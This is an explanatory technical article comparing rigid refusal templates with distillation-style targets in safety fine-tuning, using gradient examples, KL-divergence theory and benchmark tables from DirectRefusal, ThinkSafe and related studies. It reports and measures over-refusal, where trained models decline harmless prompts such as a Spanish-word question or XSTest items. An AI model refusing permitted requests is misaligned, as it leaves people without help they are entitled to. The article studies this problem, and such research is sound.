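# Do rigid refusal targets disturb unrelated model behaviour more than distillation-style targets?

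## What is a rigid refusal target, and how does a distillation-style target differ?

Developers use refusal training to teach a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on building a bomb. It normally comes late in development, when the model can already write fluently and follow instructions. Developers gather harmful prompts, choose a target for the model's replies, and adjust the model's weights to bring its output closer to that target. There are two broad kinds of target. A rigid target is a prescribed refusal text, often a stock sentence, and every other wording counts as an error. A distillation-style target comes from a second model, called the teacher, and consists of either the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word or responses sampled from those probabilities. The model being trained is called the student. In self-distillation,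 the teacher is a copy of the student, usually with an extra instruction in its prompt, for example that the request is harmful and calls for a refusal.

Both kinds of target can produce a model that refuses harmful requests, but they may differ in how they affect the rest of its behaviour. The side effect that researchers measure most directly is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, that share vocabulary with harmful ones. One asks where to buy a can of coke, another how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, which are minimally edited versions of the safe ones (killing a person in place of killing a Python process), because a model that complied with everything would otherwise get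 a perfect score. Annotators separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that system prompt, the shares fell to 14% and 15.6%. An over-refusal figure therefore depends on whether partial refusals count, and on the system prompt as well as the model's training.

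Safety training may also reduce a model's capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined that name for the drop in reasoning accuracy they saw after safety training. An emergent shift is harder to measure. It is a broad change of behaviour, perhaps of apparent character or values, that follows from training on a narrow set of cases. All these effects are usually judged against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before safety training.

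### From a target to a gradient

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the reply so far, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then picks a token, adds it to the prefix and repeats.

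Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of such a model on pairs of prompts and written responses. At each position the loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For a prescribed refusal, the total loss is the sum of these terms over its tokens, each computed given the refusal's earlier tokens. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the standard defence against jailbreaks (prompts reworded to slip past a model's refusals) in this form.

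Distillation began as a way to compress large models into small ones. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network on the full set of probabilities that a large one produced, which they called soft targets. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much less likely to be mistaken for a carrot, and the label "BMW" leaves out that difference. Similarly, a refusal label consisting of one sentence leaves out all the other acceptable sentences.

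One formula covers both cases. Write p(v) for the student's probability of token v and q(v) for the target's. The cross-entropy is

L = −Σ q(v) log p(v).

A rigid target is the special case in which q puts everything on one token. Since log p(v) equals the logit of v minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials, and since the derivative of that second term with respect to any logit is the student's probability for that token, the gradient comes out as

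∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − q(v),

where z(v) is the logit. The gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the target's. Hinton and colleagues derived this for soft targets, with an extra factor for the softmax temperature. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value lowers a token's logit and a negative value raises it.

### Four opening tokens

Suppose the student is about to reply to a harmful prompt. For simplicity, assume there are only four possible opening tokens: "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), "Sorry", "That" (as in "That isn't something I'll assist with") and "Sure". The student tends to comply. The rigid target is "Sorry". The teacher refuses 95% of the time but varies its opening.

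| Opening token | Student | Rigid target | Gradient, rigid | Teacher | Gradient, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| That | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Sure | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The two targets push "Sure" down about equally hard (0.60 and 0.55). But the rigid target also lowers the logits of "I" and "That", which are both good ways to start a refusal, while the distillation-style target raises the logits of all three refusal openings.

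The effect on probabilities takes longer to show than the effect on logits. If the logits move one full step along these gradients, the probability of "Sure" falls to about 0.40 under the rigid target and 0.41 under the teacher. "That" even rises slightly under the rigid target, from 0.10 to 0.11, because "Sure" loses so much probability that all the other tokens gain some. But the end points are far apart, because the teacher's gradient vanishes once the student matches its probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, while the rigid gradient vanishes only when "Sorry" has probability one.

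A student whose distribution exactly matches the teacher's already refuses well, complying only one time in twenty. Applying the rigid target to it again gives gradients of 0.45, −0.70, 0.20 and 0.05. The student still gets a large push, nearly all of which takes probability from other refusals. By then, training mostly changes how the student words its refusals rather than making it safer.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that when cross-entropy training has settled, the student's average entropy on the training data equals its training loss. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A student that has learned a template almost perfectly has a loss near zero, so its entropy on those prompts is also near zero, and it has in effect one way to refuse. The teacher in the example has an entropy of 1.19 nats (units of information based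 on natural logarithms), roughly that of choosing evenly among three openings. A student trained on that teacher cannot settle at a lower average entropy.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value generally depends on which distribution comes first. Forward KL averages the log-ratio of teacher to student over the teacher's probabilities, Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)]. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio of student to teacher over the student's probabilities, Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]. Cross-entropy equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. The teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient.

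In the four-token example, forward KL is about 0.71 nats and reverse KL about 1.15. The gap comes from "Sure", to which the student assigns probability 0.60 and the teacher 0.05. Reverse KL weights this discrepancy by 0.60, making it by far the largest term in the sum, while forward KL weights it by only 0.05. Using the reverse KL gradient formula from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), the gradients for the four logits are −0.39, −0.22, −0.18 and 0.80. A gradient descent step therefore still raises all three refusal logits, and it lowers the "Sure" logit more than under forward KL. The literature calls forward KL mode-covering because it grows large when the student assigns low probability to anything the teacher rates as likely. It calls reverse KL mode-seeking because it grows large when the student assigns high probability to something the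 teacher rates as unlikely.

Zucchet and Linderman show that the gradients of forward and reverse KL nearly coincide when student and teacher are close, so the choice between them does not always matter. If the example's teacher probabilities were 0.22, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.56, both divergences would be 0.0033 nats. On harmful prompts, a student that needs refusal training usually starts far from a teacher that refuses, so the choice should matter there. On harmless prompts, the teacher in self-distillation is often the same model with the same prompt, so the divergence starts at zero. With a rigid target, only forward KL is usable, because the target's zero probabilities make reverse KL infinite for any student that gives those tokens any probability.

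### Text sampled from a teacher is a soft target

A target can be flexible even if it consists of text rather than probabilities. Suppose the student never sees the teacher's four probabilities and trains with ordinary cross-entropy on single tokens sampled from the teacher. In 45% of cases the sample is "I", and the gradient on the logit of "I" is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80. In the other 55% it is 0.20. The average is −0.25, the same value the teacher's full distribution gave. The averages for the other three logits also match, at −0.20, −0.10 and 0.55.

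Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) state in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that, at any given prefix, forward KL has the same gradient as cross-entropy on the teacher's soft targets, and that fine-tuning on tokens sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of that gradient. The sampled token will be "Sorry" in 30% of cases, and the update is then identical to the rigid one. In the other 70%, the update trains the model towards a different token.

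So rigidity depends on how concentrated the targets are across the training data, and it comes in degrees. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides refusals into a boilerplate statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the particular request. The refusals in a data set can easily share a rigid opening and vary after it. A teacher's refusals can also be rigid. Röttger and colleagues noticed that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals on XSTest took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", while other models refused at length and in varied language. Refusals distilled from a teacher like GPT-4 would be almost as rigid a target as a template, whatever loss was used.

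Samples are equivalent to probabilities only on average, and real training uses a finite number of them. Hinton and colleagues listed lower gradient variance among the advantages of soft targets. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes fine-tuning the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on its own sampled responses. Teacher and student were identical, so the expected gradient at the start was zero, but instruction-following scores still fell at every learning rate large enough to be practical. The study's tentative explanation is that each finite batch differs slightly from the true distribution, so the updates move the student off its starting point, and the fixed samples then no longer match what the student would write. A data set with one sampled refusal per prompt, used for several passes of training, seems open to the same problem. For any single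 prompt it looks just like a rigid target, and the refusals vary only across prompts.

The equivalence also holds only for the prefixes in the sampled text. If the teacher always begins with a refusal, the student gets no direct training on how to continue after it has begun with "Sure". Off-policy training uses responses fixed beforehand, whether from a human author, a teacher or an earlier copy of the student. In on-policy training, the current student generates the response and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position, including positions the teacher would never have reached alone. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed this approach so that a student trains on the kind of text it produces in use. Practitioners tend to pair on-policy training with reverse KL and off-policy training with forward KL, but Zhao and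 colleagues point out that the two choices are independent and all four combinations are valid objectives.

### What the published comparisons mix

An ideal test would change only how concentrated the target is. Most published comparisons of refusal methods change several things at once, and four of these changes recur.

| Factor | What varies | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | A template, a stronger outside model, or the student itself under an added instruction | Does it matter which model wrote the target? |
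| Loss | Cross-entropy on text, forward KL or reverse KL | Does matching a whole distribution beat imitating fixed text? |
| Whose responses the student trains on | Responses fixed beforehand, or the student's current ones | What happens when refusals are trained against adversarial prompts? and When does distillation itself disturb behaviour? |
| Treatment of harmless prompts | Left out, mixed in as examples, or held in place by a benign anchor | Does the treatment of harmless prompts matter more than the refusal target? |

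A benign anchor is a loss on harmless prompts that holds the student close to the reference model.

Published methods differ in more than how rigid their refusals are. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tell the student model that a prompt is harmful, have it write its own refusals, discard those that an automatic safety filter rejects, and fine-tune it on the rest. One of their baselines is DirectRefusal, a data set from Huang and colleagues that pairs 1,000 harmful questions with a fixed one-line thought followed by a direct refusal. Both methods use plain cross-entropy on a fixed data set, but they differ in the source of the refusals and in the treatment of harmless prompts, since ThinkSafe also trains on the student's own answers to such prompts. DirectRefusal is also only partly rigid. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*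 (2026) describes how the thought "I should not answer this question!" recurs in every example, while the refusal after it refers to the specific request. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists other recipes, including SafeChain, which trains on long safety reasoning from a stronger model, and SafePath, which trains only on a short safety opening and mixes in harmless data.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a common argument for distributional targets: fine-tuning on refusal text gives a sparse signal because it only raises the probability of the target tokens, whereas KL divergence to a well-aligned model transfers a full safety profile. This is a fair description of training on a stock refusal, but it is too strong as a claim about losses in general. Text sampled from the same aligned model would give the same expected gradient at the same prefixes, only with more noise. *SafeGrad*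 replaces refusals from a data set with the original model's probabilities, so it changes both the source of the target and the loss. Akhondzadeh and colleagues change still more. Their teacher is a copy of the student from before training, and it sees the harmful request as it was before an attacker reworded it. They also use reverse KL and on-policy responses, and add a benign anchor.

Ordinary training settings can also disturb unrelated behaviour. Piskorz and colleagues distilled reasoning skills from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one, separately varying KL direction, learning rate, and whether responses were on-policy or off-policy. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the smaller model's average on seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the responses made little difference by comparison.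 Their tasks were medical, scientific and arithmetic, so the figures may not carry over to refusals. Still, Huang and colleagues trained at the higher rate and Lee and colleagues trained their own method at the lower one, so a difference between their results may be due to learning rate rather than the wording of a refusal.

Kim and Kim, for example, used a cleaner design that varied only the refusal text between runs. They took 256 harmful prompts with their refusals and had a language model rewrite each refusal into several versions (statement only, rationale only, both together, the statement moved to the middle or the end). They then fine-tuned on each version with the same loss, optimisation settings and 1,024 general instruction examples.

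## Why would training on refusals change answers to unrelated prompts?

A language model uses the same weights to answer harmful and harmless prompts. Training on the 256 harmful prompts in Kim and Kim's experiment therefore probably has some effect on how the model explains a hurricane or solves an equation. The size of the effect depends on how similarly the model represents the two kinds of prompt internally, and on how much the target responses differ from what the model would have written anyway.

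### How an update reaches other prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, apply a standard first-order formula to refusals. Take one training step on a harmful prompt x with learning rate η. The step moves each weight according to its influence on the logits for x. The same weights also influence the logits for any other prompt x′, and for a small step those change by

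Δz(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) [p(x) − q(x)].

The bracket is the gradient from the previous section, the student's probabilities minus the target's. K, the neural tangent kernel, is a matrix, the product of the logits' sensitivity to the weights at x′ and their sensitivity at x. If the logits depend on the weights in similar ways for the two prompts, K is large and the logits at x′ move along with those at x.

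At each moment in training, the refusal target affects the update only through the bracket. In the four-token example, suppose that each logit on some harmless prompt moves half as far as the same logit on the harmful one. The first full step lowers the "Sure" logit on the harmless prompt by 0.30 under the rigid target and by about 0.28 under the teacher, so the spillover is similar at first. Once the student matches the teacher, the teacher's spillover stops, but the rigid target's next step still raises the "Sorry" logit on the harmless prompt by 0.35 and lowers the "Sure" logit by about 0.03. Under the rigid target, the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" keep rising as long as training continues. This gives a theoretical reason to expect more spillover from a rigid target, but only if training continues after the model already refuses reliably, and a developer could stop earlier.

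Lu and colleagues tested for this spillover by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples plus 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models came to refuse over 90% of toxic prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts with alarming wording also rose above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training. This result comes from a single prompt, and the quality of the model's answers held up overall, but it shows that refusals can become more likely even when nothing in the prompt looks harmful.

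They also estimated the size of K for 25 toxic prompts, 25 alarming but harmless ones and 25 ordinary ones. It was high between the toxic and alarming prompts and stayed roughly constant throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the model to separate the two groups. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model's internal representations of the two groups apart before safety training, over-refusal fell. This supports the idea that the coupling causes over-refusal. However, they used XSTest's own safe prompts to separate the groups, so their results on other benchmarks are stronger evidence than their XSTest results.

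Models seem to lose knowledge through a different mechanism. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on questions it had got wrong. Of the questions it could already answer, it mostly forgot those whose gradients strongly opposed the gradients of the training questions. So a model trained on refusals can start refusing a harmless prompt because the prompt's gradient aligns with that of a harmful prompt, and can start getting a mathematics problem wrong because the problem's gradient opposes that of the harmful prompt.

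### Distance from the reference model

K is too large to compute exactly even for a model with 7 billion parameters, and nobody can list every prompt that users might send. Researchers therefore use a single number to predict the damage, usually the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model.

There is a mathematical reason for this choice. *TMS* (2026) proves that KL on a set of held-out prompts limits how much the model's average score on those prompts can change. In the slightly tighter form that Lee and colleagues prove, for any score between 0 and 1,

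|change in average score| ≤ √(KL/2).

If the KL over whole responses to a benchmark's prompts is 0.02 nats, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing, and a thousand-token solution reaches 2 nats with an average drift of only 0.002 nats per token. The bound will therefore often be too loose to help for reasoning models, and using it still requires measuring the KL on the unrelated prompts.

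Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the more convenient rule that KL measured only on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning on fixed responses with reinforcement learning. For the language models they used GRPO, which samples several responses from the current model and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested the language models for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU for general knowledge and HumanEval for coding. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, whereas fine-tuning to the same level caused much larger losses, especially when the new task was mathematics.

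Their best-known figure is an R² of 0.96, meaning that a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. It comes from a three-layer network, much smaller than the language models, that learned to classify images of digits and clothing and then trained further on the digits alone. The digit task accepted any digit of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers to a picture of a 4. Forgetting was measured on the clothing images. In the language model experiments, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the digit task.

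The digit task is still informative because it includes something close to a rigid refusal target. In one set of runs, the label was always 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, and every other correct answer counted as an error. In another, the labels came from the distribution over correct answers closest to the network's existing predictions. Training on this closest distribution caused less forgetting than any other method, including reinforcement learning. A second arbitrary labelling, which used two labels for each parity, produced the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence as the rigid one. In this setting, a rigid target seems to cause more forgetting because it moves the network further, and at equal distance it is no worse than a flexible one.

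Shenfeld and colleagues also tested other predictors of forgetting on the digit task. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in internal activations had an R² of about 0.5. They do not know why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt old knowledge. They found that training steps with a larger KL change on the digits moved the weights more in the direction that raises loss on the clothing images. This fits the argument from shared parameters but does not explain why the two are linked.

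### Where distance predicts poorly

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown). Their supervised fine-tuning came in two versions, one with responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one, Self-SFT, with the initial model's own correct responses. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and the average drop on other tasks was 0.52. They give the underlying figures for two of the models:

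| Model and training task | Self-SFT: KL | Self-SFT: drop | SFT on larger model: KL | SFT on larger model: drop | GRPO: KL | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
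| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. Between the two kinds of fine-tuning, however, the one with the higher KL caused more forgetting in only two of the six rows. KL values also can't be compared between tasks. A KL of 3.0 went with a 14-point drop for Qwen on MMLU, while a KL of 70.6 went with a slight improvement for Llama on Countdown. Pooling tasks on such different scales probably lowers the correlation, which is also not directly comparable with the R² of 0.71 from a fitted curve. Still, most comparisons of refusal targets are between fine-tuning data sets, and KL was a poor predictor of which kind of fine-tuning caused more forgetting.

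Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its on-policy data. In most settings, GRPO caused about as little forgetting without its KL penalty as with it. REINFORCE, a simpler method without GRPO's comparison within groups, also caused little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion after finding that training only on the current model's correct responses, with no penalty for wrong ones, gave results much like GRPO's.

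Other evidence is mixed too. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on new documents and correlated KL on those documents with forgetting. The correlations were all positive for synthetic news articles (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four for biomedical texts were negative (as low as −0.55). Each correlation uses only six data points, so even the signs are uncertain. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that KL correlated with forgetting under evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random changes to its weights, but not under GRPO. GRPO in that study included a KL penalty, which may have kept the KL values too similar to reveal a trend.

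These failures may occur partly because some skills are more fragile than others. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's scores by 25.4 points in mathematics and 14.9 in instruction following, but only 1.4 on a broad reasoning benchmark. The skills that suffered were mostly those the model had gained after pretraining. A single KL figure measures how much the model has changed, but not which abilities were affected. Refusal training is often applied to models that have recently acquired reasoning skills, so it may well put those skills at particular risk.

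### The cost of a refusal target

With those limits in mind, it is possible to calculate how far a given refusal target lies from the reference model. Lee and colleagues do this in the theory behind ThinkSafe, their method for training a model on its own filtered refusals. Write p(y) for the reference model's probability of giving response y to some harmful prompt. A safety filter accepts some responses, and the acceptance rate α is their total probability. Dividing each accepted response's probability by α gives p⁺, the model's own accepted distribution. Now let r be any target that contains only accepted responses. For each of these, p(y) = α p⁺(y), so

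KL(r‖p) = Σ r(y) log[r(y) / (α p⁺(y))] = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The first term is how far the model must move from the reference model to refuse at all, and it is the same for every target. The second is the extra distance that a particular target adds, and it is zero only when r equals p⁺. The closest acceptable target to the reference model is therefore p⁺, the model's own refusals in their natural proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove the same identity for responses that earn a reward.

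Suppose a model refuses a certain request 20% of the time, using one wording in 15% of cases and another in 5%. These are the costs of several possible targets:

| Target | Total KL (nats) | Excess over own mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Own mixture, 75% and 25% | 1.61 | 0 |
| Commoner wording only | 1.90 | 0.29 |
| Rarer wording only | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Foreign template with probability one in a million | 13.8 | 12.2 |

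Training on a single fixed refusal adds little KL here if the refusal uses the model's usual wording. Nearly all of the foreign template's KL comes from its wording being foreign to the model. Spreading the target's probability evenly over a thousand foreign refusals, each as unlikely as the template, would reduce the KL from 13.8 to 6.9 nats, still well above that of a single fixed sentence in the model's own style.

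The example understates the effect of rigidity in one respect, because real refusals are longer and can be worded in many more than two ways. Even a sentence made of likely tokens has a low probability as a whole. If it has thirty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its probability is about 0.0012, so training on that sentence alone starts with a total loss of 6.7 nats.

The KL in this calculation averages over the target, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' preferred predictor averages over the reference model and would be infinite for a rigid target. They call the lemma's direction reverse KL, and it predicted nearly as well on the digit task, with an R² of 0.93. The lemma also describes the target rather than the trained model, and a short or gentle training run may stop long before the model reaches the full KL.

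### Self-generated and external targets

Lee and colleagues cannot rely on sampling a model's natural refusals, because a model that usually complies produces too few. Telling the model that the prompt is harmful, which they call refusal steering, raises the acceptance rate, but it can also change the mix of accepted refusals and move the target away from p⁺.

Their theorem compares this with an external teacher whose responses pass through the same filter. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts. Let G_b and G_h be the teacher's average excess KL on harmless and harmful prompts, and H the excess that steering causes on harmful ones. The external target's average KL minus the self-generated target's is then

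(1 − λ)G_b + λG_h − λH.

The self-generated target is closer whenever this is positive. Lee and colleagues bound H using the factor by which steering multiplies the probability of each accepted response. If this factor is the same for every accepted response, H is zero. Otherwise H is at most the average of log(1 + V), where V is the variance of these factors divided by their squared mean, with responses weighted by p⁺. The self-generated target is therefore certain to be closer if (1 − λ)G_b + λG_h exceeds λ times that average.

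In the two-wording example, suppose steering raises the total refusal rate from 20% to 80%. If the wordings' probabilities rise to 60% and 20%, both wordings become four times as likely and H is zero. If they rise to 20% and 60%, the wordings become 1.33 and 12 times as likely. In that case V is 1.33, the bound is 0.85 nats and H is 0.55 nats. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the self-generated target would be closer if the teacher's two excesses added up to more than 0.55 nats.

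One of those two excesses, G_b, arises from the answers to harmless prompts, not from the refusals. The external teacher writes those answers too, whereas self-generation repeats what the model would have said. A self-generated data set could therefore change unrelated answers less even if its refusals were no better than the teacher's.

Lee and colleagues caution that the target's KL does not by itself determine downstream performance. For example, Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT trains on the initial model's own responses after a correctness filter, which is close to the approach the lemma supports, yet the small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU. The learning rate was ten times that of Lee and colleagues, which may account for much of the loss. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Qwen models, generating fresh responses at the start of each pass removed most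 of the forgetting. This fits Thinking Machines' explanation for the losses after training on a model's own samples, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own fixed data set.

### Perplexity as a check

Nobody can compute these divergences exactly for long responses, so Lee and colleagues use perplexity as a rough check. They measure each safety data set's perplexity under the student model before safety training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so a perplexity of 4 means the text is as hard to predict as an even choice among four tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 (0.44 nats per token) on the self-generated data and 7.35 (1.99 nats per token) on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples with reasoning from a larger model.

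These figures include the entropy of the data's source as well as the KL divergence, so varied text scores higher than repetitive text even when both match the model equally well. But for entropy alone to explain the gap, the entropy of STAR-1's source would have to be at least 1.56 nats per token higher than that of the self-generated data's source, which seems unlikely for carefully selected reasoning. STAR-1 is therefore probably further from the student in KL as well. That distance affected this model unevenly. After training on STAR-1, it refused 10.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 2.0% after training on its own data, but its average reasoning accuracy was slightly higher, at 65.0% compared with 64.4%.

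## Does a fixed refusal template cause over-refusal and weaker reasoning?

Much of the evidence against refusal templates comes from DirectRefusal, the data set that puts the same one-line thought before every refusal. Huang and colleagues made it by taking refusals from an existing data set and adding that line as the thinking trace (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). They fine-tuned all the weights of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 of these examples for five epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, they trained the same models on 1,000 harmful questions from SafeChain, whose refusals follow a long trace that differs from question to question. They describe no harmless prompts in either set.

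They tested their main model, s1.1-32B, on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500) and 1,000 harmful questions. All figures are percentages.

| s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |
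| After DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |

After DirectRefusal, the model was less accurate than the ordinary chat model it was built from, which averaged 40.8%. The other two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal, compared with 1 and 8 points after SafeChain.

DirectRefusal also changed the models' behaviour on harmful prompts much more than SafeChain did, which may explain some of the extra loss. But increased refusal doesn't explain all of the loss, because LIMO-32B lost its 8 points after SafeChain even though its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

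Huang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, although one of their examples may be a case of it. They asked what the f-word is in Spanish, and the model trained on DirectRefusal declined to say. They count this as a success, but many people would consider the question harmless.

### DirectRefusal on nine more models

Lee and colleagues compared DirectRefusal with ThinkSafe, their method of training a model on its own filtered refusals. They tested four Qwen3 models and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, and later added two larger Qwen3 models. ThinkSafe takes its prompts from SafeChain, and the model writes one response to each, including a thinking trace. The safety filter rejected fewer than 5% of the Qwen3 models' responses to harmful prompts, and about 13% of those from the smallest R1-Distill model. Training runs for three epochs.

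Unlike Huang and colleagues, they trained every model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. An automatic classifier judged which of XSTest's safe prompts the models refused. Their reasoning score is the average of the scores on Huang and colleagues' three benchmarks and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | XSTest refused: before | DirectRefusal | ThinkSafe | Reasoning: before | DirectRefusal | ThinkSafe |
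|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 83.6 | 6.4 | 44.95 | 40.62 | 43.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 | 64.87 | 63.98 | 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 32.0 | 2.8 | 74.47 | 74.29 | 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4 | 37.6 | 1.2 | 76.08 | 77.98 | 78.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.6 | 35.2 | 2.4 | 82.56 | 81.77 | 82.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6 | 39.2 | 4.4 | 82.69 | 82.37 | 82.85 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.0 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 53.77 | 52.87 | 57.30 |
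| R1-Distill-7B | 1.2 | 43.6 | 0.4 | 69.18 | 67.64 | 69.61 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.4 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 67.68 | 62.94 | 67.57 |

Over-refusal rose on all nine models after DirectRefusal, by between 8 and 78 points. After ThinkSafe, it never rose by more than 3 points.

The effect on reasoning was much less consistent. DirectRefusal lowered the average scores of Qwen3-0.6B and R1-Distill-8B by more than 4 points each, and both models got worse on all four benchmarks. Six other models lost less than 2 points. Qwen3-8B gained 1.9 points, but the gain came entirely from GPQA, where every training method compared raised its score by at least 7 points. Its average on the other three benchmarks hardly changed (84.5% before and 84.2% after). A model can therefore refuse more than a third of XSTest's safe prompts and still reason as well as before.

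These losses are also far smaller than those in the original experiment. Qwen3-32B lost 0.3 points with DirectRefusal, while s1.1-32B, a model of the same size, lost 30.9 in the original. The most likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues trained all the weights, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA. But the models also differ, and the data may too, since Lee and colleagues list WildJailbreak as the source of their DirectRefusal examples, whereas Huang and colleagues used BeaverTails-refusal. A refusal template does not seem to be enough by itself to cause a large loss of reasoning ability.

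Despite its extra over-refusal, DirectRefusal was generally no safer than ThinkSafe. Lee and colleagues measured harmful responses on three benchmarks: HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak. On average, DirectRefusal reduced Qwen3-4B's rate from 29.8% to 24.2%, while ThinkSafe reduced it to 5.8%. But DirectRefusal had the lower average on two models, Qwen3-0.6B (30.7%, against 37.4% for ThinkSafe) and R1-Distill-8B (21.9% against 24.9%).

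The fixed refusal template worked best on StrongReject, which asks for harmful help openly. R1-Distill-8B's rate of harmful responses fell from 54.0% to 0.6% there, but only from 49.7% to 32.6% on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised requests. A model that had learned to react to alarming words would behave this way, and would also refuse the safe prompts in XSTest.

### Other differences between the two methods

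ThinkSafe differs from DirectRefusal in the source of its refusals and its use of harmless prompts. It also keeps the thinking traces and trains for much longer. With eight examples per update, DirectRefusal takes 625 updates over five epochs, while ThinkSafe takes roughly 15,000 over three, assuming nearly all of SafeChain's 40,000 examples pass the filter.

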